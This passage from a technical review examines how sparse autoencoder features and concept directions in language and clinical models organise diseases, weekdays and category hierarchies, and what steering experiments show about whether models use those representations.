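$$v_C = W_{\text{dec}}\,(\bar z_C - \bar z_{\neg C})$$

where the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the decoder vectors. Suppose a "chest pain" feature has an average strength of 3 on circulatory notes and 1 elsewhere, an "insulin" feature averages 1 and 2, and no other feature differs. The circulatory direction is then twice the decoder vector for chest pain minus the one for insulin. Because the decoder only adds vectors, this is the same as an ordinary concept vector computed from the rebuilt activations. It leaves out only what the autoencoder fails to rebuild.

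The researchers first tested how well a single feature picks out a chapter. They measured this with AUC, here the chance that a note from the chapter activates the feature more strongly than a note from outside it. At the best layer, the best single feature scored 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. A linear probe, which can use every entry of the activation, scored 0.90 to 0.93 in 10 of the 11 models. So in the better Qwen models, one feature out of 65,000 or more contains most of the information about a chapter that any linear method could extract.

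The scores were almost as high in the earliest layers as in later ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues take this as a sign of a reusable circuit that runs through the whole network, but differences in vocabulary are a simpler explanation. The average of a note's activations in an early layer is not much more than an average of word vectors, and cardiology notes use different words from orthopaedic ones. The notes also have a section that states the diagnosis, which the researchers left in, at least when they asked the models to classify the notes. Barenholtz's averages of word vectors scored about as well at identifying the emotion of a story, so the chapter scores may not require much more than vocabulary. The probe can't show which explanation is right because it uses the same activations.

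### Specificity and transfer

The researchers tested what the features respond to by counting how many of the ten best features for each chapter were active on other kinds of text. The table gives the range across the five Qwen models (four for chapter titles).

| Text | Active features out of ten |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis on its own, such as "acute myocardial infarction" | 2.0 to 2.7 |
| Title of the chapter | 1.3 to 2.9 |
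| Notes from the adjacent chapter | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Sentences about geography, sport and food | 0.016 or fewer |

The features therefore detect more than disease names, although a label of a few words also gives them far fewer chances to activate than a long note does. The comparison with the adjacent chapter is fairer because those notes are also full discharge summaries. It suggests that features for circulatory disease mostly do not activate on respiratory notes.

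These counts are hard to reconcile with the AUCs. The paper gives a count of ten for full notes from the chapter itself, which follows from how it chose the features. A feature active on all of those notes and on at most 6% of notes from the adjacent chapter would separate the two chapters with an AUC of at least 0.94, but the best features scored only 0.80 to 0.92 against all the other chapters together. Either the features are more active on distant chapters than on the adjacent one, or they are not active on every note from their own. "Adjacent" refers only to the order of chapters in the ICD, where blood diseases come just before mental disorders.

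The transfer test changed the style of the text. Without any refitting, the researchers applied the chapter directions to questions written by patients. They report how much of the advantage over guessing remained:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{AUC on questions} - 0.5}{\text{AUC on notes} - 0.5}$$

For Qwen3.5-27B this was (0.815 − 0.5)/(0.868 − 0.5), or 86%. For Qwen3-8B-Base it was 45%, with an AUC of only 0.63 on the questions. The other three Qwen models were in between, and all five did much better than shuffled labels. This is the best evidence that the directions represent more than the habits of one hospital's doctors. But patients also name body parts and diseases, so it doesn't rule out vocabulary as an explanation.

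The published list of chapters also contains errors. It lists codes 460–519 under the circulatory system, though they belong to respiratory disease, and several later chapters are shifted in the same way. The counts per chapter add up to 9,217 notes, not 8,617. If the shift affected the labels themselves, the groups could still be separable, but some directions would have the wrong names.

### Separate chapters and neighbouring diseases

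All of these tests measure whether a model can tell chapters apart, but a map of neighbourhoods requires related diseases to lie closer together than unrelated ones. Suppose the directions for heart, lung and skin disease are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A probe could separate the three perfectly, but every pair has a cosine of 0, so heart disease is no closer to lung disease than to skin disease. The chapter results support the claim that chapters are separable, but they aren't evidence about which chapters are neighbours. Researchers would have to compare the directions with each other to find that out.

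Zhu, Duan and Li (2026), in *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*, made this kind of comparison for mental health. They used an existing dataset of posts from 28 Reddit communities, 17 of them about mental health and 11 about subjects such as personal finance and fitness. They ran the posts through two Qwen embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and averaged the vectors for each community. They then compared the distances between communities with distances based on an expert table of symptoms.

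The expert distance between two communities is the share of their combined symptoms that they don't have in common. If one condition involves low mood, fatigue and poor sleep, and another involves worry, fatigue and poor sleep, they share two of four symptoms, so their distance is 0.5. Across the 17 mental-health communities, the rank correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.63 for the larger one.

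With all 28 communities, the correlations rose to 0.70 and 0.74, but these figures are less informative because the expert table lists no symptoms for the other 11 communities. A model can do well just by separating mental health from everything else, and that division alone has a correlation of 0.71 with the expert distances.

Zhu and colleagues also checked for other explanations on the full set. Emotional tone (valence, arousal and dominance) accounted for almost none of the agreement. Topics accounted for much more, and controlling for them reduced the smaller model's correlation from 0.70 to 0.42. So conditions with similar symptoms tend to be neighbours, partly because people discuss them alongside the same subjects. This evidence covers one branch of medicine and comes from online communities, whose members may not have a diagnosis. There is even less evidence on physical diseases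 in language models, and it consists mostly of examples such as the immunology neighbourhood in Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Models that read records instead of prose

Some medical models learn from sequences of codes instead of words, with each diagnosis, test result or prescription as one token, so shared vocabulary can't explain how they group diseases. *Revealing Interconnections between Diseases* (Ermilova, Kornilov and colleagues, 2025) compared such models with text models on more than 1,600 ICD-10 categories. Med-BERT, trained only on patients' code sequences, produced the clearest clusters, which closely matched the ICD chapters. General-purpose text models, which were given a short description of each category, produced looser clusters. Ermilova and colleagues suspect that the text models' uniformly high similarity scores come from terms shared by diseases in the same chapter.

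A chapter can therefore emerge from the diagnoses patients receive, as the theory of co-occurrence predicts, but this doesn't always happen. A small model that the team trained on MIMIC-IV codes showed the weakest clusters of all.

In *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer of this kind to fill in missing diagnoses in the histories of 502,383 volunteers in UK Biobank, a British health study. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer. The two autoencoders had 7,712 alive features, and the researchers catalogued each one on a card listing the diagnoses, ages, dates and other conditions that go with it.

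A card can easily mislead. A feature for reflux (the rise of stomach acid into the gullet) will seem to be associated with gastritis, because many people with reflux also have gastritis. Antal and colleagues therefore calculated what each feature's diagnoses would lead one to expect. If $\pi_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on diagnosis $t$, and $B_t$ is how often that diagnosis normally comes with gastritis, the expected rate is

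$$Q = \sum_t \pi_t B_t$$

If 80% of a feature's activation is on reflux and 20% is on ulcers, and the normal gastritis rates are 30% for reflux and 50% for ulcers, the feature's expected gastritis rate is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50% = 34%. Only a rate well above this would show that the feature also represents something about gastritis.

One feature passed this test easily. Nearly all its activation was on reflux, and 99.6% of that activation came from patients who also had gastritis, compared with an expected 31.2%. Adding an earlier gastritis diagnosis to 128 reflux records activated the feature in 98.4% of them. The researchers also tried to delete earlier gastritis diagnoses from 128 records in which the feature was active, but only 42 had one. The feature stayed active in 87 of the 128 records (68%). Those 87 include the 86 records with nothing to delete, so the deletion must have switched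 the feature off in 41 of the other 42.

Other features divided a diagnosis by age or season. One was active on appendicitis in people under about 30, and another on asthma that began in spring. Features like these split a single disease by type of patient rather than grouping related diseases, so a nearest-neighbour list for "asthma" in this model could include several versions of asthma before any other lung disease. Antal and colleagues also gave the model each code's ICD block and chapter as inputs, so it can't be used to test whether the ICD's groups would emerge without that information.

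One feature represented an artefact of record-keeping. It activated almost only on diagnoses that volunteers had reported themselves, mostly with the date 1 July. This is consistent with a default date for people who remember only the year, though the calendar pattern alone might have suggested a summer disease. When the researchers moved these diagnoses to 15 June, the feature switched off, and when they moved other diagnoses to 1 July, it switched on in 90.6% of cases.

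*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) studies how features change with depth in a model that predicts the next event in a patient's record, such as a diagnosis, laboratory result or drug. The figures are for outpatient records.

| | Input layer | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Features active on only one code | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Average number of codes per feature | 2.9 | 29.9 |
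| Features confined to one category, such as drugs | 85.3% | 4.4% |

Single-code detectors are to be expected at the input, because the vector for an event contains little besides the event itself and the dictionary has 3,072 features for a vocabulary of 220 codes. By layer 6, the model has mixed in information from the rest of the record. In a version trained on intensive-care records, one feature combined high troponin, a sign of heart damage, with a high white-cell count. Another was active on three kinds of drug that doctors use together to sedate patients on ventilators.

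The sedation feature represents a treatment given to patients who may have quite different diseases. A broad feature is also not necessarily useful. When Sainsbury and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care at the Boston hospital from the first 48 hours of records, the features had an AUC of 0.836, compared with 0.864 for counting the codes and 0.914 for the full activations. The dictionary had therefore lost information that was useful for predicting deaths. Only 21% of the layer-6 features reappeared when the researchers retrained the dictionary from different seeds, and they treat individual features as illustrations.

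### Adding the hierarchy to the map

Researchers who want a model to follow the ICD can give it the hierarchy. In *SMI*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical papers, with a method that adds the hierarchy to BioBERT's vectors without further training. The method, also called SMI, sums BioBERT's vectors for the descriptions at all five levels of the path to a diagnosis. One such path includes endocrine disease, diabetes with complications (a label that appears at two levels), type 2 diabetes, and type 2 diabetes with kidney complications.

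They sorted the diagnoses into as many clusters as there are major disease categories, then scored how well the clusters matched the categories using normalised mutual information, where 1 again means identical groups. BioBERT scored 0.39 and SMI 0.77.

Much of this gain follows from the arithmetic. Suppose BioBERT gives two heart diseases the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which have a cosine of 0, and gives their category the vector (0, 0, 2). Adding the category vector to both gives (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2), which have a cosine of 4/5 = 0.8. Any two diseases in the same category get a shared term, and close relatives share up to four of the five terms. The result shows that the vectors now contain the hierarchy, which is expected because it was added to them.

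Training on medical knowledge has a similar effect. Song and colleagues tested how well vectors could identify which ICD codes are ancestors of which, using a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall. BioBERT scored 44. SapBERT, trained on lists of medical synonyms, scored 67. HiTs and OnT, two encoders trained on hierarchies or ontologies, scored 65 and 62. SMI scored 69 with no training, so access to the hierarchy seems to matter more than how a model gets it.

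The extra information is most useful for rare diseases. BioBERT placed broad categories closer to their true parent than to unrelated concepts 85.1% of the time, but this fell to 58.6% for the most specific codes. A model trained on few cases of a rare kind of diabetes can use what it learned about diabetes in general. Thukral and colleagues found that models predicted hospital admissions better with the hierarchy than without it in 26 of 28 comparisons. In one of their two models, they added learned vectors for the first one, two and three characters of each code, so S72.001A also received vectors for S, S7 and S72.

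A map made this way is useful for prediction, but it can't show that a model discovered the relations between diseases. Even when a method is given the hierarchy, patients' records can make the map depart from it. *Risk Horizons* (2026) learned positions for medical codes from both the hierarchy and co-occurrence, and placed pairs linked by co-occurrence much closer together than pairs linked by the hierarchy.

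### Biology, writing or billing

A cluster of heart diseases might form because the diseases have common causes, because doctors describe them in the same words, or because hospitals record them together. These explanations are hard to separate in discharge notes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that ICD chapters largely correspond to hospital departments, so a circulatory feature may partly detect how cardiologists write. Comparing notes on the same disease from different departments would help measure this effect.

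Using only the primary code removes only some of the effect of billing. Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, warn that hospitals can omit codes, assign the wrong ones or enter them late, and that coding practices differ between institutions. A model that matches the ICD labels very closely may also have learned some of these coding habits.

In TRAIL-UKB, a psoriasis feature was associated with variants near a gene already known to affect the risk of psoriasis, although the model had received no genetic data. This is weak evidence that the feature captures biology beyond the diagnosis itself, because 99.9% of the feature's activation was on psoriasis diagnoses, and almost any marker for having psoriasis would show the same association.

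The strongest evidence that these maps reflect biology comes from data that don't depend on a doctor's choice of words. Holland and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of three models, one each for abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory tests. They kept 397 concepts that predicted later disease, and linked those whose strengths were most correlated across patients. The map had neighbourhoods for liver, kidney and heart disease. Concepts for fluid in the abdomen and chest were close to laboratory concepts for low albumin, a blood protein. Fluid buildup and low albumin are both known to accompany cirrhosis of the liver. Nearly half of the imaging concepts described findings that the radiology reports didn't consistently mention.

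This map is based on which concepts activate together rather than on their directions, so it shows which problems affect the same patients. It also includes concepts for tubes, drains and the after-effects of surgery, which reflect treatment. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) analysed a model of intensive-care measurements and found that features for the same organ were only slightly more alike than features for different organs, with average similarities of 0.107 and 0.008. Part of this difference came from a training rule that discouraged features from mixing organs.

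## Curves and hierarchies inside a neighbourhood

Some neighbourhoods are a single scale divided into pieces, as when the neighbours of "Monday" are the other days of the week. Others mix a general concept with its special cases, such as "lung disease" and "asthma". A list of nearest neighbours makes both kinds look like sets of separate concepts, so researchers tell them apart by looking at the shape the members form and at which members are active together.

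### The circle of weekdays

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for concepts that need more than one dimension. In the simplest version of their method, they linked any two features whose decoder vectors had a cosine above a threshold, and treated each connected set as a cluster. They then rebuilt the models' activations from one cluster at a time and plotted the results. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century each lay around a circle in order. The radius varied with how strongly the concept was present, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

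A two-dimensional shape can represent two separate features instead of one. Latitude and longitude, for example, may be separate features because they can vary independently. Engels and colleagues therefore counted a shape as one feature only if no rotation would split it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. They ranked 1,000 clusters in GPT-2 by how nearly each met this condition, and the weekdays came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. They couldn't explain why they found so few other shapes that made sense.

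They also tested whether models compute with the circle, using prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly and Meta's Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers located the circle in the activations for the weekday, moved the activation to another day's position on the circle, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. In Mistral, they also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and the predicted day depended mainly on the angle. GPT-2 has a circle of weekdays too, but it got only 8 of the 49 questions right, about as many as it would by guessing, so having the circle does not guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

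Seven points on a circle, one for each day of the week, could still be seven separate features. Anthropic suggested in July 2024 that continuity would be evidence against this, for example if "midnight on Tuesday" lay between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Mistral with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early phrase lay closer to Sunday and the late one closer to Tuesday. The model therefore has positions between the days, which a list of seven neighbouring concepts would omit.

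### Spanning a curve or covering it with tiles

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, start from a picture in which such curves are the normal case. A manifold, in their sense, is a curved, low-dimensional shape along which the values of one concept lie. An activation is then a sum

$$x = p_1 + p_2 + \dots$$

where each $p_i$ is a point on a different shape and only a few shapes contribute at a time. For "It was 20 degrees on Wednesday", the sum would include a point on a temperature line and a point on the weekday circle. If every shape is a straight ray from zero, this becomes the usual sum of directions. Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that real models follow the formula exactly.

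Researchers looked for shapes in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B by filling in templates such as "They are {age} years old." Ages and temperatures lay along lines, weekdays around a circle, years along a helix, and colours on a bowl-shaped surface with hue varying around it.

They then steered activations along the shapes. For the weekdays, they found the centre of each day's activations and moved an activation in small steps from one centre to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. Along the way, they recorded the probability of each day as the answer to "What day is it?" They describe the changes in output as smooth and predictable, but give no effect sizes. The path between neighbouring centres was straight, so the full path was a polygon that stayed close to the curve. A comparison with a straight path from Monday to Thursday, through the middle of the circle, would have shown whether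 the curve itself matters or only the positions of the days.

A sparse autoencoder can only build these curved shapes by adding together straight directions. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish several ways it can do this. In one, called capture, a small, fixed group of features spans the whole shape. Suppose the weekday circle has radius 1 and its centre is at (2, 2). Two features, one for each axis, can rebuild every point on it. The point at 30 degrees, for instance, is 2.87 times the first feature plus 2.5 times the second. Both features are active on every weekday, and neither represents a particular day.

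A dictionary with spare features can instead tile the circle, with each feature active on only part of it. In the cleanest case, called shattering, there might be one feature for each day, with no two active together. In the mixed regime, called dilution, many overlapping features cover the circle. Several are active at any point, the active set changes gradually along the curve, and no small group of features can reconstruct the whole circle.

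To see when each regime arises, the researchers made 48 synthetic shapes of eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in a space of 128 dimensions. Each data point was a sum of points from four of the shapes. They trained autoencoders with 512 features on these data and varied the limit on how many features could be active at once from 3 to 25. At the lowest limits, unrelated shapes shared features. At somewhat higher limits, compact groups of features spanned whole shapes, and at the highest, each shape had many redundant features.

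The paper reports that capture peaks near four active features. This is hard to reconcile with its own definition of capture, because each data point mixed four shapes and a circle alone needs two features to span it. The paper's method for grouping features worked best with about 8 to 16 active features, which fits the definition better.

In Llama, dictionaries of several designs mostly showed dilution. When the researchers rebuilt each shape from a growing number of features, the reconstruction kept improving even with many more features than the number of dimensions the shape occupies. On the years helix, some features were active on years with the same final digit, while others carried information about the decade. Someone looking for a "1994" feature in such a dictionary might find none, although the activations represent the year clearly. The concept would be a combination of features,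 each also active on other years.

### Why similar directions are not enough

Features that share a curve may not be close together on a map of directions. The two features that captured the circle in the example are at right angles, so their cosine is 0, the same as for two unrelated concepts. If seven features tile a circle and point from its centre to the seven days, the cosine is 0.62 for neighbouring days, −0.22 for days two steps apart and −0.90 for days three steps apart. Sunday and Tuesday would then appear in a list of Monday's nearest neighbours, but Thursday and Friday would be among the most distant features in the dictionary.

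Engels and colleagues could recover circles from cosines because their clustering linked features through chains of neighbours, such as Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Chaining works for a tiled circle if the similarity threshold is low enough, but it can't join two features at right angles.

Bhalla and colleagues group features by activity instead. They fit an Ising model, from the physics of magnets, to the pattern of activity across all the features. Let $s_i$ be 1 when feature $i$ is active and −1 when it isn't. A pattern's score is the sum of $h_i s_i$ over every feature and $J_{ij} s_i s_j$ over every pair of features. The probability of the pattern is proportional to $e$ raised to that score.

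The number $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between features $i$ and $j$ after controlling for all the others. It is positive if the two are active together more often than expected and negative if less often.

Suppose "Monday" and "Thursday" features are each active on 10,000 of a million tokens. If they were unrelated, they would share about 100 tokens by chance. If they share none, their plain co-activation score is 0, close to that of an unrelated pair, but their coupling is strongly negative. Bhalla and colleagues group features with strong couplings of either sign, because captured shapes produce positive couplings and shattered shapes produce negative ones. Dilution produces both, which makes its groups the hardest to recover.

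Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on nine Llama features, the top three each for colours, days and temperature. The couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one feature is active when another is) separated the three groups most clearly, while decoder cosine failed to separate them. The test was small, but the geometry predicts this failure. When they applied the method to a whole dictionary without labels, it recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group that nobody had looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error in scientific text. They still call this grouping a workaround, because many features respond to a mixture of things and blur the couplings.

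### How many features one shape can use up

If a dictionary can keep lowering its error by tiling a common shape more finely, it may spend features there that could have represented rarer concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this would happen. They suppose that the $i$-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a shape with $n$ features falls as $n^{-\beta}$. A small $\beta$ means that each shape can absorb a great many features, with a little improvement from each. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of concepts that a dictionary of $N$ features covers grows only as

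$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and $\beta$ at 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large covers only five times as many concepts. Even one such shape can greatly reduce coverage. In a simulation where the most common concept was a shape with a very small $\beta$ and all the others were single directions, a dictionary of 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts.

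Whether real dictionaries behave like this depends on the shapes. When the researchers trained autoencoders on points from hollow spheres, the loss kept falling slowly as they added features, and $\beta$ was about 0.05 for spheres of six to eight dimensions. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss stopped improving after about two features per dimension. Strengths can't be negative, so each axis needs one feature for each direction. Engels and colleagues had seen this kind of variation in the weekday circle, whose radius depends on intensity. Michaud and colleagues regard this as probably the strongest argument against the worry, but they leave the question open.

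The researchers also looked for direct signs of fine tiling. If hundreds of features crowd onto one low-dimensional shape, each should have a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. For public dictionaries trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, they plotted the cosine between every decoder vector and its nearest neighbour. The values were well above those for random directions, but few were close to 1. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 features had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. In a dictionary of about 262,000 features, all of these neighbours were dead, and many of the live features paired with them responded to single digits or letters. The researchers wonder whether training had begun to tile a shape there and then switched off features that came too close together.

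A dictionary for Inception-v1, an older image model, had a meaningful fraction of nearly parallel features. These may be duplicates, which the dictionary's training penalty did little to prevent.

The Gemma cosines are evidence against very fine tiling, but a dictionary could still use several times as many features for a shape as the shape has dimensions. On a circle, neighbouring features reach a cosine of 0.97 only when they are within 14 degrees of each other, which takes at least 26 evenly spaced features. Seven weekday features spread evenly around a circle would not reach that cosine, and neither would the overlapping sets that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama if their directions were moderately spread out. We therefore can't infer how many concepts a neighbourhood contains from its number of features.

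### Categories as polytopes

Animals form nested categories, with birds and fish under "animal" and owls under "bird", rather than lying along a scale as dates do. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025, first released in 2024) proposes representing a category by the convex hull of its members' vectors, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. For a category with a few members, this is a polytope, a flat-sided solid with members at its corners.

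They prove that the members of a category form a simplex if the model can give them any combination of probabilities. A simplex is a triangle for three members and a tetrahedron for four, with no member inside the shape formed by the others. A model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of the activation and the word's vector. If the vector for "fish" lay halfway between those for "bird" and "mammal", its score would always be the average of theirs, so the model could never give both "bird" and "mammal" a higher probability than "fish".

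The theory requires the vector for a child concept, such as "bird", to be the vector for its parent, "animal", plus a refinement at right angles to the parent vector. Nava and Wyart (2026) explain in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* that this is because steering from "bird" to "fish" should change the kind of animal without changing the probability that the text is about an animal.

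Let "animal" be (2, 0, 0), "bird" (2, 1, 0) and "fish" (2, −1, 0). All three have the same component along the "animal" direction. The cosine between "bird" and "fish" is 3/5 = 0.6, which makes them fairly close neighbours, but the refinements added to "animal" to get them, (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), point in opposite directions. If models represent hierarchies this way, a high cosine between siblings may reflect only the parent they share. Two lung diseases, for example, could be neighbours because both are lung diseases, even if their refinements point in opposite directions.

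Park and colleagues found support for the theory in Google's Gemma, using 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by "is a" relations. They later found support in Llama 3 as well. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports the same pattern for human languages. Four related languages form a tetrahedron roughly at right angles to the direction for their family, and more similar languages are closer together.

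These shapes are weaker evidence than they look, because four points chosen at random in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost certain to form a tetrahedron. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the polytopes and right angles occur practically everywhere, even where the theory gives no reason to expect them.

Other researchers failed to find the right angles at all. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) applies the method of Park and colleagues to 120 pairs of mathematical concepts, each an ancestor and a descendant, in two reasoning models. For each pair, it measures the cosine between the parent's vector and the step from parent to child. The theory requires 0, but the cosines were −0.67 to −0.68, against −0.70 for unrelated concepts. For two vectors of equal length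 with cosine $\rho$, this quantity is

$$-\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

which is −0.71 when the two are at right angles. Parent and child were therefore almost as far apart as two concepts with nothing in common. At least for mathematics in these models, a parent concept would not stand out among its child's nearest neighbours.

Nava and Wyart offer a simpler explanation for the hierarchical pattern where it does appear. Karkada and colleagues derived the ring of months from word counts, but their theory did not explain hierarchies. Nava and Wyart extend it by assuming that words co-occur more often the closer they are in WordNet, which they confirm in text. From this assumption they prove that the main axes of a set of word vectors split the hierarchy from coarse to fine. In a small tree of organisms, the first axis is roughly constant, the second separates animals from plants, and the next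 two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Both word2vec vectors and the vectors Gemma uses to score its output words show this order.

Hierarchical geometry can thus arise without a special mechanism for handling categories. Because of this geometry, a map that plots only the top few axes shows the broad branches but leaves out the axes along which closely related concepts differ.

### Whether dictionaries learn hierarchies

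A hierarchy is useful only if its features behave like general and specific concepts when the model processes an input. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) set out criteria for this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* They tested six kinds of autoencoder on activations from two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and from the positions in Gemma-4 that represent parts of an image. Because the data was visual, their results may not carry over to text.

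One of the designs has a hierarchy built in. For the others, the researchers inferred the links between features from their activity. They counted one feature as the parent of another if at least 90% of the second feature's activity, weighted by strength, occurred while the first was active. They required each feature to have a clear meaning and set six other requirements. The table shows how an ordinary TopK dictionary performed.

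| Requirement | Tennis example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A child is more specific than its parent | "Tennis racket" is narrower than "tennis" | Strong |
| Children of one parent are similar | "Tennis racket" and "tennis serve" are related | Strong |
| An active child comes with an active parent | A picture of a tennis racket activates "tennis" too | High, because of how they chose the links |
| The parent is usually at least as strong as the child | "Tennis" is at least as active as "tennis serve" | Low |
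| An active parent usually comes with an active child | "Tennis" is seldom active alone | Low |
| Parent and children grow stronger together | A stronger "tennis racket" goes with a stronger "tennis" | Low |

A feature's specificity can be measured by how similar its images are to each other. On ImageNet, an image collection with a known hierarchy, the child class scored as more specific than its parent in 94% of cases, so the measure seems sound.

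The low scores come largely from feature absorption. In the familiar hard form, the "tennis" feature is inactive on a picture of a tennis racket because the "tennis racket" feature has taken over its share of the activation. Grandien and colleagues also describe a soft form, in which both features stay active but the parent ("tennis") weakens as the child ("tennis racket") strengthens. Across a set of pictures, "tennis racket" might rise from 2 to 5 while "tennis" falls from 4 to 1, even though the evidence for tennis has not weakened. Every design they tested had many parents that behaved this way.

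Absorption makes it risky to infer from an inactive feature that a concept is missing. A "lung disease" feature might be inactive on a text about asthma even though the model represents asthma as a lung disease. Absorption can also hide the hierarchy. If "tennis" is inactive on half of the racket pictures, the pair falls below the 90% threshold and the link never enters the graph, so the scores omit the worst cases of hard absorption.

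The hierarchies were mostly shallow. On CLIP, the TopK graph contained 2,120 of the dictionary's 6,144 features, with only about 80 below the second level. An autoencoder trained at several levels of sparsity at once did better, with 3,341 features in the graph and 1,147 below the second level. The design with a built-in hierarchy activated parent and child features together as intended, but the child features rarely had a coherent meaning.

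Some of the learned groups were sensible. In one for birds, "chicken" had roosters, hens and eggs beneath it, though the group also included angels, probably because of their wings. Another group put swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables under "pool". CLIP learned from images paired with captions, so a shared word was enough to group these different scenes together.

At the lower levels, closely related features became hard to distinguish from duplicates. In the deepest CLIP hierarchy, about 1,700 features were active together with their closest sibling on more than half of the images that activated either. Some of these pairs may represent slightly different concepts, and others may be a single concept that the dictionary stores twice.

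## Intervention experiments on whether the model uses the map when it reasons

When two features are nearly always active together, researchers can't tell just by watching them whether the model treats them differently. They have to change one and see what happens to the output. Such experiments can support three different claims, and it is easy to take a result as evidence for a stronger claim than it supports.

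The weakest claim is that a model represents a concept, such as asthma. A probe that detects asthma in new texts is enough to show this. A stronger claim is that the representation affects the output. To show that, researchers have to change the activation along the asthma direction and compare the outputs with and without the change. They also need to try changes of the same size in other directions, because any large enough change will affect what a model writes.

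The strongest claim is that the model used the concept of asthma as a step in reaching a particular answer. Suppose a prompt describes a patient who wheezes at night, and the model recommends an inhaler. Researchers would have to show that the wheezing activated the asthma features and that these features made "inhaler" more likely. Ideally, replacing the asthma features with those of another disease would also change the recommendation to a treatment for that disease.

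A model can meet one of these standards and fail the next. GPT-2 has a circle of weekdays but can't calculate with it. A model might start writing about asthma when researchers add the asthma direction, yet answer the question about wheezing from a memorised link between "wheeze" and "inhaler". Adding a direction shows only that the model can respond to it, so removing it while the model processes a text where it was already present is a better test of whether the model was relying on it there.

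### Steering with a landmark

In the best-known steering experiment, from 2024, Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its highest recorded value, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Anthropic also presented the steered model to the public. According to its *Golden Gate Claude*, turning up the feature made Claude's responses focus on the bridge. Fixing a feature for transport infrastructure at five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have.

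The researchers interpreted each feature using texts that activated it, then steered with it on texts where it was inactive. The effects matched their interpretations, which is evidence that the features do more than detect a topic.

Features for code affected the model's answers as well as the topics it wrote about. One feature is active on many kinds of programming error. Setting it to three times its maximum activation made the model produce an error message for correct code. Setting it to minus five times the maximum made the model give the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. Another feature is active on functions that add numbers. The researchers turned it up while the model read a function that multiplies 1 by 2. The model answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum.

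These strengths are far beyond anything in ordinary text, so the experiments are better evidence of what the model can be made to do than of what it normally does. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a follow-up on whether steering could reduce social biases, describes the original tests as qualitative. The tests also involved one feature at a time, so the bridge feature's effect doesn't show whether the neighbouring Alcatraz feature would have had a similar effect.

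### Steering with emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues measured the effects of many directions from the same map. They wrote 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people, and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between them in pairs, showing every pair in both orders. They used the 4,032 choices to compute an Elo score for each activity, a rating based on wins and losses that is also used to rank chess players. Being trusted scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping with the fraud scored 583.

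They then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured the emotion vectors on the words describing the activity. The "blissful" reading correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and the "hostile" reading at −0.74.

To test whether the emotion vectors affect the model's preferences, the researchers split the activities into two halves and added a vector, half as long as a typical activation, to the tokens of one half. "Blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons against an equally rated one would now win about 77% with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors they tried, the effect of steering with a vector had a correlation of 0.85 with that vector's original correlation between reading and preference.

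That figure is impressive, but the 35 vectors aren't independent tests, because many are close neighbours and adding similar vectors should have similar effects. A single pleasant-to-unpleasant axis could produce most of the pattern. So the main axis of the emotion map seems to matter for what Claude says it prefers.

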